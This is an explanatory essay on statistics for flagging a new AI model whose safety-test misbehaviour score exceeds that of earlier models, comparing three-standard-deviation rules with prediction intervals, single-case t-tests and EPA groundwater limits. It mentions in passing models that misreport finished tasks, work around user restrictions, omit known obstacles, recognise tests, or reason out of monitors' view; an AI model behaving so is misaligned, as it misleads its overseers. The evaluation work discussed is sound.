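# Prediction intervals and three-standard-deviation rules for judging whether a new AI model falls outside the range of earlier ones

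## The question, the rule and the kinds of interval

Companies that build large AI models test each new one for misbehaviour before releasing it. They might count how often it lies about having finished a task, or how often it works around a restriction set by a user. Evaluators usually have scores for a few earlier models on the same test, and want to know whether the new model's score is unusual. This is an example of a general statistical problem, which is to judge whether a new observation lies too far from a small sample of past ones to have plausibly come from the same source.

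People often use the three-standard-deviation rule to judge whether a new model falls outside the range of earlier ones. They calculate the average and standard deviation (a measure of scatter) of the earlier scores, and flag the new model if its score is more than three standard deviations from that average. A prediction interval is a range, computed from the same earlier scores, that contains the next single score with a stated probability. Both methods use the average plus or minus a multiple of the standard deviation, but a prediction interval is wide enough to allow for the uncertainty in estimating these two quantities from a few scores. The rule makes no such allowance. With five earlier models, its false-alarm rate, the probability of flagging a model that comes from the same population as the earlier ones, is about 5 per cent instead of the 0.27 per cent that people associate with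 three standard deviations.

### Five earlier models and a new one

In an invented example, five earlier models misbehave on 2.0, 2.6, 3.1, 3.4 and 3.9 per cent of the prompts in a test, and a new model misbehaves on 5.5 per cent. The five earlier models are the reference sample, and their mean score is 3.0 per cent.

The standard deviation measures the typical distance of a score from the mean. To calculate it, the evaluator subtracts the mean from each score, which gives −1.0, −0.4, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.9, then squares these differences and adds them to get 2.14. Dividing by four gives the variance, 0.535, and the square root of the variance is the standard deviation, 0.73. The evaluator divides by four instead of five because the scores lie a little closer to their own mean than to the mean of the population they come from, so dividing by five would tend to underestimate the variance.

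The new score is 2.5 percentage points above the mean, or 3.4 standard deviations (2.5 / 0.73). The rule's limits are 0.8 and 5.2 per cent, so the new score of 5.5 per cent is outside them.

The evaluator has to leave the new model out of the reference sample. Pooling all six scores raises the mean to 3.4 and the standard deviation to 1.21, which puts the new model only 1.7 standard deviations above the mean. No score among six can lie more than 2.04 standard deviations from the mean of the six, because an extreme score increases the standard deviation as well as its own distance from the mean. A pooled sample needs at least eleven models before the three-standard-deviation rule can flag any of them.

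### Why three standard deviations came to mean "rare"

The usual justification for the three-standard-deviation rule comes from the normal distribution, the symmetrical bell-shaped curve that many natural measurements roughly follow. Its mean and standard deviation define it completely. About 68 per cent of values lie within one standard deviation of the mean, about 95 per cent within two, and 99.73 per cent within three. The remaining 0.27 per cent, or about one value in 370, lie farther out. Half of those are unusually low, so an evaluator concerned only with unusually high misbehaviour would expect a false alarm about once in 740 models.

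This calculation assumes that the distribution is normal and that the evaluator knows its mean and standard deviation. Misbehaviour rates near zero probably aren't normally distributed, since they can't fall below zero but have plenty of room to rise. If the evaluator assumes nothing about the shape, Chebyshev's inequality guarantees only that no more than one value in nine (11 per cent) lies beyond three standard deviations from the mean. And with data from five models, the evaluator can only estimate the mean and standard deviation.

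Walter Shewhart, a physicist who worked on quality inspection for the Bell telephone system, popularized the use of three standard deviations. He drew the first control chart in 1924 and described the method in his 1931 book *Economic Control of Quality of Manufactured Product*. On a control chart, a factory plots measurements of its product in order of time, between two horizontal lines three standard deviations from the average. When a point falls outside the lines, engineers look for a specific cause, such as a worn tool or a bad batch of material. Shewhart defended the number three mainly on economic grounds. With narrower limits, engineers would have looked for causes that didn't exist, and with wider ones they would have missed real faults. He also had a great deal of data. In a later book he advised against declaring a process stable until at least twenty-five successive samples of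 four items had stayed within the limits, a total of a hundred measurements.

Medical laboratories adopted the same kind of chart. *Prediction interval* (Coskun, 2024) describes how a laboratory measures a control sample on at least twenty days before putting a new instrument into routine use, then accepts later readings that fall within two standard deviations of the mean. In its example, thirty made-up daily glucose readings average 4.21 millimoles per litre with a standard deviation of 0.07. The next reading should then fall between 4.07 and 4.35, and a reading of 4.50 would need an explanation.

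Even twenty or thirty readings give only estimates of the mean and standard deviation, so strictly the laboratory should widen its limits a little. Coskun calculates that, for 95 per cent coverage, the multiplier rises from the textbook 1.96 to 2.09 when the standard deviation is estimated from twenty readings. He considers the difference small enough to neglect in practice. For a newly installed instrument with few readings, he doesn't recommend the textbook multiplier and uses a wider prediction interval instead. An evaluator with five earlier models is in a position much closer to that of the laboratory with the new instrument than to that of Shewhart's factory.

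### Three intervals, three questions

Statisticians distinguish three kinds of interval, and confusing them is an easy way to get the comparison of models wrong.

A **confidence interval** is a range meant to contain an unknown fixed quantity, most often the true mean of a population. For the five scores, a 95 per cent confidence interval for the average misbehaviour rate of models like these runs from about 2.1 to 3.9 per cent. This is not the range where individual models fall. The model that scored 2.0 per cent is outside it, though nobody considered that model unusual. With more reference models, the interval would keep narrowing around the mean, but the models' scores would vary as much as before.

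A **prediction interval** gives the range where the next model's score should fall if that model comes from the same population as the earlier ones, which is what the evaluator wants to know. Its stated probability, such as 95 per cent, applies to only one future observation.

Contini, Spence and Stanley (2024), in *Introducing prediction intervals for sample means*, warn that people sometimes read confidence intervals as prediction intervals, and cite simulations in which 95 per cent confidence intervals captured future results much less than 95 per cent of the time. In their example, a laboratory tests 100 adults in a town for a substance in the blood and finds an average of 80 parts per million, with a standard deviation of 15. A 95 per cent confidence interval for the town's true average runs from about 77 to 83. If the laboratory plans to test another 200 people, the prediction interval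 for their average is slightly wider, 76.35 to 83.65, because the second sample's average will also vary by chance. For a single further adult, the case that corresponds to a new AI model, the same data give a prediction interval from roughly 50 to 110.

A **tolerance interval** contains at least a stated share of the population, with a stated confidence. For example, an evaluator might want to be 90 per cent confident that the limits cover at least 95 per cent of all models of this kind. The confidence level is needed because the reference sample may be unrepresentative. If five models happen to score close together, limits computed from them will be too narrow for every later model, not just for one. An evaluator who plans to set the limits once and use them to judge many models therefore has reason to prefer a tolerance interval to a prediction interval.

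The three-standard-deviation limits are none of these intervals. They would enclose 99.73 per cent of a normal population if the sample's mean and standard deviation equalled the true ones, but they make no allowance for the likely difference between the sample values and the true ones.

These methods assume that old and new models are drawn at random from the same population. This is an idealisation, because developers build each model using the lessons, and often the training data, of the last. Contini and colleagues list the assumption of a common population first among the limitations of prediction intervals. They also point out that when a result falls outside the interval, either chance produced it, as happens in 5 per cent of cases with a 95 per cent interval, or something about the population has changed. An evaluator can't tell which from the interval, or whether 5.5 per cent is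 dangerous. If 3 per cent was already intolerable, a new model in the middle of the range would be intolerable too.

### Differences between models and errors of measurement

The five scores vary for two reasons, which call for different remedies. The first is between-model variation, meaning that the models' true scores differ. A model's true score is the rate an evaluator would find with unlimited testing. The second is measurement error, the gap between a model's measured score and its true one. It arises because the evaluator used a limited number of prompts, ran each a limited number of times, and graded the answers imperfectly.

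Suppose that each of the five models answered 1,000 independent prompts. If a model's true rate is 3 per cent, its measured rate will typically be off by about 0.54 percentage points from sampling error alone. The observed standard deviation among the models was 0.73 points, so a good part of their apparent difference could be noise. Subtracting the sampling variance from the observed variance leaves a between-model standard deviation of about 0.49 points. With 10,000 prompts per model, the sampling error would fall to about 0.17 points, but the between-model standard deviation would still be 0.49 points and the sample would still contain only five models.

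The rule becomes unreliable when the measurement error in the new model's score differs from that in the reference sample. If the evaluator tests the new model on only 100 prompts, a typical model with a true rate of 3 per cent will misbehave six or more times in about one test in twelve. The rule would flag it, because six in a hundred is above the limit of 5.2 per cent. Contini and colleagues note that a prediction interval allows only for sampling error, not measurement error. For model scores, the point is arguably narrower. The scatter of the reference sample already includes any measurement error in the earlier tests, but it doesn't account for changes in the measurement, such as fewer prompts or a stricter grader.

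### What developers and evaluators publish

Most published comparisons of a new model with earlier ones include far fewer than five earlier models. Developers usually report their safety tests in a system card, a document released with the model, such as OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026).

*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes OpenAI's summary, in which the company reports that its two new models "performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations" but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. OpenAI also found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was in a test. In each case OpenAI compares the new models with only one earlier model, which is too few to calculate a standard deviation.

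Longer comparisons are difficult because the tests change. The alignment chapter of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published ten weeks earlier, covers coding deception and a broken search tool under the heading of deception. The GPT-6.2 card has a section called "Blocker Deception", which the earlier chapter lacks. A developer can fill such a gap by running the new test on old models, if it still has them. Scores for general capability are more plentiful, but Mowshowitz thought that OpenAI's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (a single number that combines many benchmarks) still had too few points to tell whether the new model was on the trend or above it.

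Where developers do show uncertainty, they mostly show measurement error. In *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, on the blog statsforevals, Ian Arawjo of the Université de Montréal reports that most error bars in recent releases extend one standard error either way, and that many are not clearly labelled. The standard error is the typical distance between a measured average and the true value, and a bar of this length has only about a 68 per cent chance of covering the true value. The one report he came across with labelled 95 per cent confidence intervals was from METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models. He also cites a count of 445 benchmark papers, of which 16 per cent had run any statistical test. Better error bars would help a reader judge how precisely a developer has measured each model, but even perfect ones would not directly show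 how much models ordinarily differ.

Formal safety policies mostly rely on fixed thresholds. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which covers twelve developers, most policies describe dangerous levels of capability and compare a model's test results with those levels, not with the results of earlier models. The European test for a "similarly safe or safer" model is an exception. OpenAI has since proposed capability limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the continuation of a text, and has published the figures for its own models over time. These figures are closer to a reference sample, but InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), relaying TechCrunch, reports that outsiders can't verify them and that OpenAI's chief scientist concedes they are hard to compare between laboratories.

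Other proposals do compare new models with earlier ones, but measure the difference in other ways. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) is about whether new designs let models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. It suggests measuring how much a design change improves a model's performance without written reasoning, relative to its performance overall, and comparing that ratio with the historical trend. In a companion document, Redwood Research defines a measure of how long a chain of computation a model can carry out between readable steps, and recommends that companies report it as a multiple of the figure for a publicly known model. Neither document contains a cut-off in standard deviations.

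*TokenScanner* (2026), a method for finding hidden triggers in small add-ons to image-generating models, sets its cut-off using a proper reference group. It scores a set of harmless add-ons and flags a new one if its score reaches the set's ninetieth percentile. It fixes this threshold before the evaluation starts and accepts that about one harmless add-on in ten will raise an alarm. The approach doesn't need a normal distribution, but it does need enough reference models for the ninetieth percentile to be meaningful, and five are too few.

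No AI developer seems to have published a rule that flags a new model when it lies a set number of standard deviations, such as three, from the average of a sample of earlier models. The three-standard-deviation rule is a common convention that evaluators can easily bring from other fields.

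## A single patient against a small control group

Neuropsychologists, who study how brain damage affects thinking and perception, often have only one patient with a given injury. To find out whether she has lost an ability, they test her and a few healthy controls and judge whether her score is abnormally low compared with theirs. The patient corresponds to the new AI model, and the controls correspond to the reference sample of earlier models.

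Researchers used to make this comparison with a z-score, the patient's distance from the controls' mean divided by the controls' standard deviation. They looked it up in a table of the normal distribution, where −2 would put her below about 98 per cent of healthy people. The three-standard-deviation rule is the same method with a fixed cut-off. Rittmo and McIntosh explain in *The R package singcar*, a guide to free software for single-case comparisons, that the method is flawed because it treats the mean and standard deviation of a small sample as if they were those of the whole population.

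In 1998 John Crawford and David Howell proposed replacing the z-score with a modified t-test that accounts for the size of the control group. Sokal and Rohlf had already published the formula in 1981 for use in biology, but Crawford and Howell made it popular among neuropsychologists. The same formula gives the actual false-alarm rate of the three-standard-deviation rule for any number of earlier models.

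### Why the z-score exaggerates

The mean of five scores is usually slightly off, but error in the standard deviation matters more. With five scores from a normal population, the sample standard deviation (s) is smaller than the true one (σ) about 59 per cent of the time, and less than half of σ about 9 per cent of the time. When s is half of σ, the limits of the three-standard-deviation rule are only 1.5 true standard deviations from the mean, and about 13 per cent of ordinary models fall outside them.

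Samples in which s is too large don't make up for this. If s is one and a half times σ, the limits move out to 4.5 true standard deviations and false alarms almost disappear. But the textbook rate is only 0.27 per cent, so the rate can't fall by more than 0.27 percentage points. Averaged over many reference samples, the false-alarm rate is well above 0.27 per cent.

With only five scores, the 95 per cent confidence interval for σ is wide, running from 0.60s to 2.87s. The five earlier models in the invented example had a standard deviation of 0.73 percentage points, so σ could plausibly be anywhere from 0.44 to 2.10. The new model, which misbehaved on 5.5 per cent of prompts, was 2.5 points above their mean. That is 5.7 standard deviations if σ is 0.44, which would be extraordinary, and 1.2 if σ is 2.10, which would be unremarkable. With twenty earlier models, the interval for σ would narrow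 to between 0.76s and 1.46s.

### The t-test, step by step

The derivation in WPI's *Predicting a Future Observation*, a set of teaching notes from Worcester Polytechnic Institute, starts with the gap between a new score and the mean of the old ones. Suppose that all the scores come from a normal population with mean μ and standard deviation σ, both unknown. The evaluator has n earlier scores with mean x̄, and a new score x. The gap x − x̄ has two parts:

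x − x̄ = (x − μ) − (x̄ − μ)

The first part, x − μ, is the new model's own distance from the true mean, and its variance is σ². The other part, x̄ − μ, is the error in the estimated mean. An average of n scores varies less than a single score, so the variance of this error is only σ²/n. The new model is not in the reference sample, which makes the two parts independent, and the variances of independent quantities add up even when one quantity is subtracted from the other. The variance of the gap is therefore

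σ² + σ²/n = σ²(1 + 1/n)

With five earlier models, the variance of the gap is 1.2σ², so its standard deviation is 1.095σ. If the evaluator knew σ, she could divide the gap by σ√(1 + 1/n) and look up the result in a table of the normal distribution.

She doesn't know σ, so she uses s instead:

t = (x − x̄) / (s√(1 + 1/n))

This quantity varies more than a normal one because its denominator also changes from sample to sample. It follows the t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom, the number of independent pieces of information used to calculate s. The number is n − 1 rather than n because the differences between the n scores and their mean always add up to zero, so the last difference follows from the others. A t distribution looks like a normal distribution with fatter tails, especially when there are few degrees of freedom. Five per cent of a normal distribution lies more than 1.96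 standard deviations from the mean. For a t distribution with four degrees of freedom, the corresponding value is 2.78.

Turning the formula round gives the prediction interval:

x̄ ± t* × s√(1 + 1/n)

Here t* is the cut-off from the t distribution that leaves the chosen false-alarm rate outside, such as 2.78 for a 5 per cent rate with five earlier models. A score lies outside the 95 per cent prediction interval exactly when the two-sided t-test gives a p-value below 0.05. (A p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if the new score comes from the same population.)

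In WPI's example, a researcher gives an artificial pancreas to four diabetic rats and measures their blood sugar an hour after a dose of glucose. The readings are 266, 149, 161 and 220 milligrams per 100 millilitres, with a mean of 199 and a standard deviation of 54. The standard deviation times √(1 + 1/4) is 60.8, and multiplying that by 3.18, the t* value for three degrees of freedom, gives the margin on either side of the mean. The next rat's reading should fall between 5.6 and 392.4, a range too wide to be much use for spotting an unusual rat.

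The correction matters less in larger samples. Stephen Luko and Dean Neubauer give an example with 22 adhesion tests on metal alloy specimens in ASTM Standardization News (2011), the magazine of an engineering standards body. The results have a mean of 13.71 and a standard deviation of 3.55. The formula gives limits of about 6.2 and 21.3 for the next specimen, while the textbook multiplier of 1.96 would give 6.8 and 20.7.

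Evaluators can also go wrong by counting repeated tests of one model as several new models. NIST's *PREDICTION LIMITS*, a software manual page from the US standards institute, has a more general formula for the mean of m new observations, with √(1/n + 1/m) in place of √(1 + 1/n). In its example, five earlier measurements average 50.10 with a standard deviation of 1.31, and the 95 per cent limits for the mean of three new measurements are 47.44 and 52.76. For one new measurement, they would be 46.1 and 54.1. An evaluator who runs one new model three times would be wrong to use the narrower limits, because the three runs share one true score and together only measure that model more precisely.

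All of this assumes a normal population, and both WPI and NIST warn that the assumption matters when there is only one new observation.

### The rule's real false-alarm rate

The formula also gives the false-alarm rate of the three-standard-deviation rule. If a new score is exactly three sample standard deviations from the mean, t equals 3/√(1 + 1/n) in absolute value. With five earlier models, that is 2.74. The false-alarm rate is then 5.2 per cent, the share of a t distribution with four degrees of freedom that lies above 2.74 or below −2.74.

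| Earlier models | False-alarm rate of the three-standard-deviation rule | Multiplier for a 5% false-alarm rate | Multiplier for a 0.27% false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12.2% | 4.97 | 22 |
| 5 | 5.2% | 3.04 | 7.3 |
| 10 | 1.9% | 2.37 | 4.3 |
| 20 | 0.9% | 2.14 | 3.5 |
| 30 | 0.6% | 2.08 | 3.3 |

These rates are two-sided, so they count unusually low scores as well as high ones. An evaluator who worries only about high misbehaviour can halve them. With five earlier models, she would then have a false alarm for about one in 38 new models, compared with one in 740 under the normal distribution.

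Most of the excess comes from not knowing σ. If the evaluator knew σ and had to estimate only the mean, the two-sided rate with five models would be about 0.6 per cent. Coskun's multiplier of 2.09 for a laboratory with twenty readings allows only for uncertainty in the standard deviation. Allowing for uncertainty in the mean as well raises it only to 2.14.

With five earlier models, the three-standard-deviation rule happens to be almost the same as a 95 per cent prediction interval, which extends 3.04 standard deviations either side of the mean. With three models the rule amounts to an 88 per cent interval, and with twenty to a 99 per cent one. Two evaluators who both report that a model "exceeded three standard deviations" may therefore have evidence of very different strength.

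For an actual false-alarm rate of 0.27 per cent, an evaluator needs limits 7.3 standard deviations from the mean with five earlier models, and about 22 with three. If three earlier models misbehaved on an average of 3 per cent of prompts, with a standard deviation of 0.73 percentage points, she would flag a new model only if it misbehaved on more than 19 per cent.

### The five models again

The new model in the example was 3.4 standard deviations above the mean. Under a normal distribution, the two-sided p-value is 0.0006, or about one in 1,600. The t-test divides 3.4 by 1.095 to get 3.12, and with four degrees of freedom the p-value is 0.036, or about one in 28. The new model is still outside the 95 per cent prediction interval, which runs from 0.8 to 5.2 per cent, but it is well inside the interval with a false-alarm rate of 0.27 per cent, which runs from −2.3 to 8.3 per cent. A rate cannot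 be negative, so an evaluator using that interval could never flag a new model for misbehaving unusually little.

The p-value also estimates how unusual the patient's score is, which neuropsychologists often value more than knowing whether the result is significant. Rittmo and McIntosh show that half the two-sided p-value estimates the share of the population that would score further from the mean than the patient, in the same direction. Their example is DF, a patient whose brain damage impairs her ability to recognise shapes. Most people who lift two objects of equal weight feel that the smaller one is heavier, and the researchers expected DF to be less prone to this illusion when she judged size by sight. She scored 0.03, while 28 controls averaged 0.16 with a standard deviation of 0.08. The test gives t = −1.72 and a one-sided p-value of 0.048, so an estimated 4.8 per cent of healthy people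 would score lower than she did.

That share is an estimate, and Rittmo and McIntosh give it a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.95 to 12.47 per cent. The same method applied to the five AI models gives an estimate that 1.8 per cent of models would misbehave more than the new one, with a confidence interval from practically zero to about 16 per cent. The new model could therefore be almost unique or a fairly ordinary bad model.

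Crawford, Garthwaite and Porter recommended in 2010 that researchers still report the z-score as a measure of how big the difference is, because it doesn't depend on the size of the control group. Researchers can fairly say that the new model scored 3.4 standard deviations above the mean of the earlier ones, as long as they don't use the normal distribution to convert that figure into a probability.

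### Simulations, and t-tests that make things worse

The wrong t-test can do worse than the z-score. In *Single case research in neuropsychology*, Crawford and Garthwaite (2012) examined five t-based methods that researchers had used to compare a patient with controls. A simulation can measure how often a test gives false alarms by repeatedly drawing a control group and a "patient" from the same normal population. Because the patient has no real deficit, any deficit the test reports is a false alarm.

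Crawford and Howell's test and a prediction interval that Barton and colleagues had introduced to the field both kept the false-alarm rate at its intended level. The two are equivalent as significance tests. The other three methods turned out to be a single method in different forms. Crawford and Garthwaite judged them unfit for purpose because they produced more false alarms than even the z-score.

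A post on the blog Minding the Brain (2012) explains why the faulty tests flag too many healthy people. They check whether the patient differs from the average control, but the researcher wants to know whether the patient scores below nearly all controls. Hardly anyone is exactly average, and adding controls makes the estimate of the average more precise, so the tests flag more healthy people.

When a test is meant to have a one-sided false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, using a z-score raises the rate to about 10 per cent with five controls and 6 per cent with twenty. A test against the controls' mean, also set at 5 per cent, divides the patient's distance from the mean by the standard error, s/√n, instead of s√(1 + 1/n). Its actual false-alarm rate is about 22 per cent with five controls, 36 per cent with twenty, and 43 per cent with a hundred. An evaluator would make the same mistake by flagging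 a new model because it lies outside the confidence interval for the earlier models' mean.

Neuropsychologists also look for dissociations, in which a patient does unusually badly on one task relative to another. An evaluator might likewise want to know whether a model's lying has risen out of proportion to its other misbehaviour. If both scores are in the same units, she can subtract one from the other for each model and apply the ordinary test to the differences. If she first has to convert each score to a z-score, the difference no longer follows a t distribution, so Crawford and Garthwaite developed an approximate test. Rittmo and McIntosh report that in simulations this test's false-alarm rate barely exceeded the intended level, even with five controls, as long as the patient's two scores were not extreme. When both scores were eight standard deviations from the mean in the same direction,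 the rate reached 35 per cent. A model that is far worse than its predecessors on both measures could therefore be wrongly flagged as disproportionately bad on one of them.

### When the new model is in its own reference sample

Pooling the new model with the five earlier ones limits its score to 2.04 standard deviations from the mean. For N models in total, the limit is (N − 1)/√N.

The limit is reached when all the earlier models score zero and the new one scores d. The mean of all N scores is d/N, so the new score lies d(N − 1)/N above it. The squared distances from the mean add up to d²(N − 1)/N, and dividing by N − 1 gives a variance of d²/N. The standard deviation is therefore d/√N, and the new model is (N − 1)/√N standard deviations from the mean. This figure doesn't depend on d, so it is the same whether the new model misbehaves on 5 per cent of prompts or 95. Any scatter among the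 earlier models lowers it. The limit is 2.85 for ten models in total, just too low for the three-standard-deviation rule, and 3.02 for eleven.

*Multiple Outliers in Small Samples* (Chamness and Traylor, 2016) describes how engineers at the data-storage company EMC ran into the single-outlier limit, which it credits to a 1988 paper by Ronald Shiffler. EMC's backup systems kept their data on groups of 14 disks. To find failing disks, the engineers scored each one by how busy it was compared with the group mean, in standard deviations. None of the more than 600,000 disks on record scored above 3.474, because the highest possible score in a group of 14 is 13/√14, or about 3.474, however badly a disk is performing. The team that supplied the data had attributed the maximum to physical constraints.

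Chamness and Traylor also prove that the limit is lower when there is more than one outlier, because each inflates the standard deviation and so makes the others harder to detect. If a group of 14 disks has two equally extreme outliers, neither can be more than 2.36 standard deviations from the mean. The group would need at least 21 disks before the three-standard-deviation rule could flag them.

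Grubbs' test is a correct test for an outlier inside the sample. NIST's *Grubbs' Test for Outliers* gives an example with eight measurements of a uranium isotope. Seven lie between 199.31 and 202.18, and the eighth is 245.57. The eighth is about 37 standard deviations above the mean of the other seven, but only 2.47 above the mean of all eight, which is almost exactly the maximum possible for eight values. The three-standard-deviation rule would therefore miss it. Grubbs' test uses a lower cut-off, 2.03 for eight values, and rejects it.

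Grubbs' test and Crawford and Howell's test are closely related. If t is the Crawford and Howell statistic for the new model, its distance from the pooled mean, in pooled standard deviations, is

(N − 1)/√N × √(t² / (N − 2 + t²))

For the six AI models, t is 3.12 and the formula gives 1.72. This is below Grubbs' one-sided cut-off of 1.82 for six values, so his test doesn't flag the new model. Crawford and Howell's test, however, gives a one-sided p-value of 0.018. The results differ because Grubbs' test is for someone who looks at all six scores and then picks out the most extreme, so it allows for six chances of finding an outlier. The evaluator doesn't need that allowance because she knew which model was new before she saw any scores.

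Even when the new model is left out of the calculation, an outlier among the earlier models can inflate the standard deviation and hide a bad new score. Suppose the worst of the five had misbehaved on 5.5 per cent of prompts instead of 3.9. The standard deviation would rise from 0.73 to 1.33, and a new model with the same 5.5 per cent would be only 1.6 standard deviations above the mean. A new score that equals the worst of five earlier ones can never be more than 1.79 standard deviations above their mean. An evaluator may have good reasons to exclude a bad earlier model from the reference sample, but if she decides after seeing the new score, the stated false-alarm rate no longer holds.

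### The cost of wider limits

Wider limits produce fewer false alarms but miss more models that really differ from the earlier ones. Suppose a new model comes from a population whose mean is three true standard deviations higher than that of the earlier models. With five earlier models, the three-standard-deviation rule flags it about 55 per cent of the time. The prediction interval with a false-alarm rate of 0.27 per cent flags it only about 7 per cent of the time. That interval would have an even chance of flagging the new model only if the population mean were between six and seven true standard deviations higher.

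The stricter interval's power against the same shift rises with the number of reference models, from roughly 21 per cent with ten to roughly 34 per cent with twenty, and approaches 50 per cent as more are added. It can't go higher, because even when the evaluator knows μ and σ exactly, half of the models from a population whose mean is three standard deviations higher will score below the cut-off.

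Neuropsychologists face the same limit on power. McIntosh, in *The problem of power in single-case neuropsychology*, observes that they have given far more attention to false positives in these comparisons than to false negatives. Rittmo and McIntosh calculate power using the non-central t distribution, which describes how t varies when the patient really differs. In their example, healthy people average 100 on a test with a standard deviation of 15, and the patient's expected score is 70, two standard deviations lower. A one-sided test at the 5 per cent level has 57.8 per cent power with 15 controls and 58.2 per cent with 16. With five controls, power would be about 44 per cent, and even with an unlimited number it could not exceed 64 per cent.

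Adding controls helps less here than enlarging the sample does in most experiments, because it reduces only the noise in the controls' mean. The variance of the gap between the patient's score and that mean is σ²(1 + 1/n), which falls from 1.2σ² with five controls towards σ² as n grows. It can't fall below σ² because there is still only one patient. An evaluator can measure a new model's score more precisely with extra test runs, which raises power if measurement error makes up much of the scatter.

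### Is the rule good enough as a screen?

An evaluator could defend the three-standard-deviation rule as a screen for models that deserve a closer look, which may take no more than a day of reading transcripts. With five earlier models, the rule has a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, a conventional level for a statistical test, and it catches far more real changes than the interval that restores the rate to 0.27 per cent. Rittmo and McIntosh argue that in some applications missed deficits may do more harm than extra false alarms. Safety testing is plausibly one of them, because a miss could put a dangerous model into use, whereas a false alarm only takes up some staff time.

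I think this defence is right about the error rate. Nobody with five earlier models should insist on a false-alarm rate of 0.27 per cent, because the test would miss almost everything. But it does not justify a multiplier of three. An evaluator who accepts 5 per cent false alarms should use the multiplier that gives that rate, which is about three for five models but 4.97 for three models and 2.14 for twenty. If she always uses three, her false-alarm rate is 12.2 per cent with three models. With twenty models, her test is needlessly strict and catches only about 51 per cent of shifts of three true standard deviations, while a 95 per cent prediction interval would catch about 79 per cent.

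The defence also depends on what people do with a flag. Suppose that one new model in ten comes from a population whose mean is three true standard deviations higher, and the rest are ordinary. Among 1,000 new models, each compared with its own five earlier ones, the rule would flag about 55 of the 100 from the higher population and 47 of the 900 ordinary ones, so nearly half the flags would be false. Someone who believed the 0.27 per cent figure would expect only two or three false flags, and might delay a release or publish a warning because of a single flag. If only one new model in a hundred came from the higher population, about nine flags in ten would be false.

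Checking more metrics also produces more false alarms. With twenty independent metrics and five earlier models, an evaluator should expect about one false alarm for every ordinary model she tests.

The t-test needs no more data than the rule and hardly any more arithmetic. An evaluator can choose a false-alarm rate based on how much work a closer look would take, look up the multiplier for her number of earlier models, and report the p-value alongside the flag. For the model that misbehaved on 5.5 per cent of prompts, a p-value of 0.036 is a reasonable reason to read its transcripts, but only weak evidence that anything about it has changed.

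## Groundwater monitoring with one background sample and many later tests

Crawford and Howell's t-test compares one patient with one control group on one score. An evaluator of AI models seldom makes only one comparison, and may use the same five reference models to judge each of the next several releases on dozens of metrics. Operators of landfills and hazardous-waste sites in the United States have had the same problem since the 1980s, when federal rules first required them to check whether waste was leaking into the groundwater.

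The operator of a waste site drills some wells upstream of the waste and others downstream, following the flow of the groundwater. The upstream wells provide the background sample, which corresponds to the reference sample of earlier models. Each later reading from a downstream well corresponds to a new model's score. If a reading is significantly above background, the operator must begin more extensive monitoring, so false alarms create unnecessary work.

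The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA)'s *Unified Guidance* (2009) explains how to set the limits. It mostly recommends upper prediction limits, the one-sided version of a prediction interval. The formula works with as few as three background readings, but EPA warns that the limit is then so high that most contamination goes undetected. It advises at least eight readings, which take two years to collect from one background well sampled four times a year.

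### A cap on false alarms for the whole site

Even a modest site needs many tests. In one of EPA's examples, an operator checks ten wells for five substances twice a year, which makes 100 tests. If each test has a false-alarm rate of α and the tests are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm among r tests on a clean site is

1 − (1 − α)^r

With α at 1 per cent, 100 tests a year give a 63 per cent chance of at least one false alarm. EPA's *Unified Guidance* recommends capping that chance at 10 per cent a year for the whole site, however many tests the operator runs. By the formula, meeting the cap requires an α of about 0.105 per cent for each of 100 tests, or 0.033 per cent for each of 320.

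EPA chose 10 per cent as a compromise between avoiding false alarms and detecting leaks, but states can choose another figure, such as 5 per cent. The cap applies to a single year, so over a ten-year permit a clean site that just meets it would have about a 65 per cent chance of at least one false alarm, if the years were independent. The rules therefore let an operator show that an alarm came from a sampling mistake, a laboratory error or natural variation in the water.

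Very high limits would easily meet the cap alone, so EPA also sets a standard for power. A test should detect a rise of three background standard deviations at least 55 to 60 per cent of the time, and a rise of four at least 80 to 85 per cent of the time. These figures are based roughly on the power of a 99 per cent upper prediction limit with ten background readings. That limit is 2.96 sample standard deviations above the mean, so EPA's benchmark is almost exactly a three-standard-deviation rule with ten reference models, flagging only high scores.

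### Retesting

A single reading can't satisfy both standards on a site with many tests and few background readings. EPA's solution is to take another water sample when the first reading exceeds the limit. In a "1-of-2" plan, the well passes if either reading is within the limit. The guidance also includes 1-of-3 and 1-of-4 plans, in which one reading within the limit out of three or four is enough. The "modified California" plan requires at least two of three new samples to be within the limit if the first reading exceeds it.

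These plans work because clean water seldom gives several high readings in a row by chance. Suppose a site runs 200 tests a year and caps its yearly chance of a false alarm at 10 per cent. Without retesting, each reading could have only a 0.053 per cent chance of exceeding the limit by accident. If readings were independent, that chance could rise to 2.3 per cent under the 1-of-2 plan, 8.1 per cent under 1-of-3 and 15.2 per cent under 1-of-4. Retesting therefore allows a lower limit, which makes a real leak easier to detect.

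EPA gives the example of a municipal landfill where eight downstream wells are each evaluated for five substances twice a year. The operator compares new readings from each well with six earlier readings from the same well. Without retesting, the limit would have to be about six standard deviations above the mean. With retesting, it falls to 3.46 standard deviations under the 1-of-2 plan, 2.41 under the 1-of-3 plan, 1.81 under the 1-of-4 plan and 2.97 under the modified California plan.

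The multiplier is as high as 3.46 because the operator compares both the first reading and the retest with the same six background readings. If those six happen to lie close together, the limit is too low for both. If the two comparisons were independent, each reading could have a 3.6 per cent chance of exceeding the limit, and a multiplier of about 2.4 would be enough.

### The luck of one reference sample

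The 95 per cent in a 95 per cent prediction interval is an average over all the reference samples an evaluator might have drawn. Over many comparisons, she would get that average rate if she drew new reference models each time. If she reuses the same five models, the errors in that sample carry over to every comparison, so her false-alarm rate depends on which five she has.

With five reference models from a normal population, the true false-alarm rate of a 95 per cent prediction interval varies widely from sample to sample. It is 1 per cent or less for about half of all samples, above 5 per cent for about a quarter, and roughly 24 per cent or more for one in twenty. The evaluator can't tell from the five scores which kind of sample she has.

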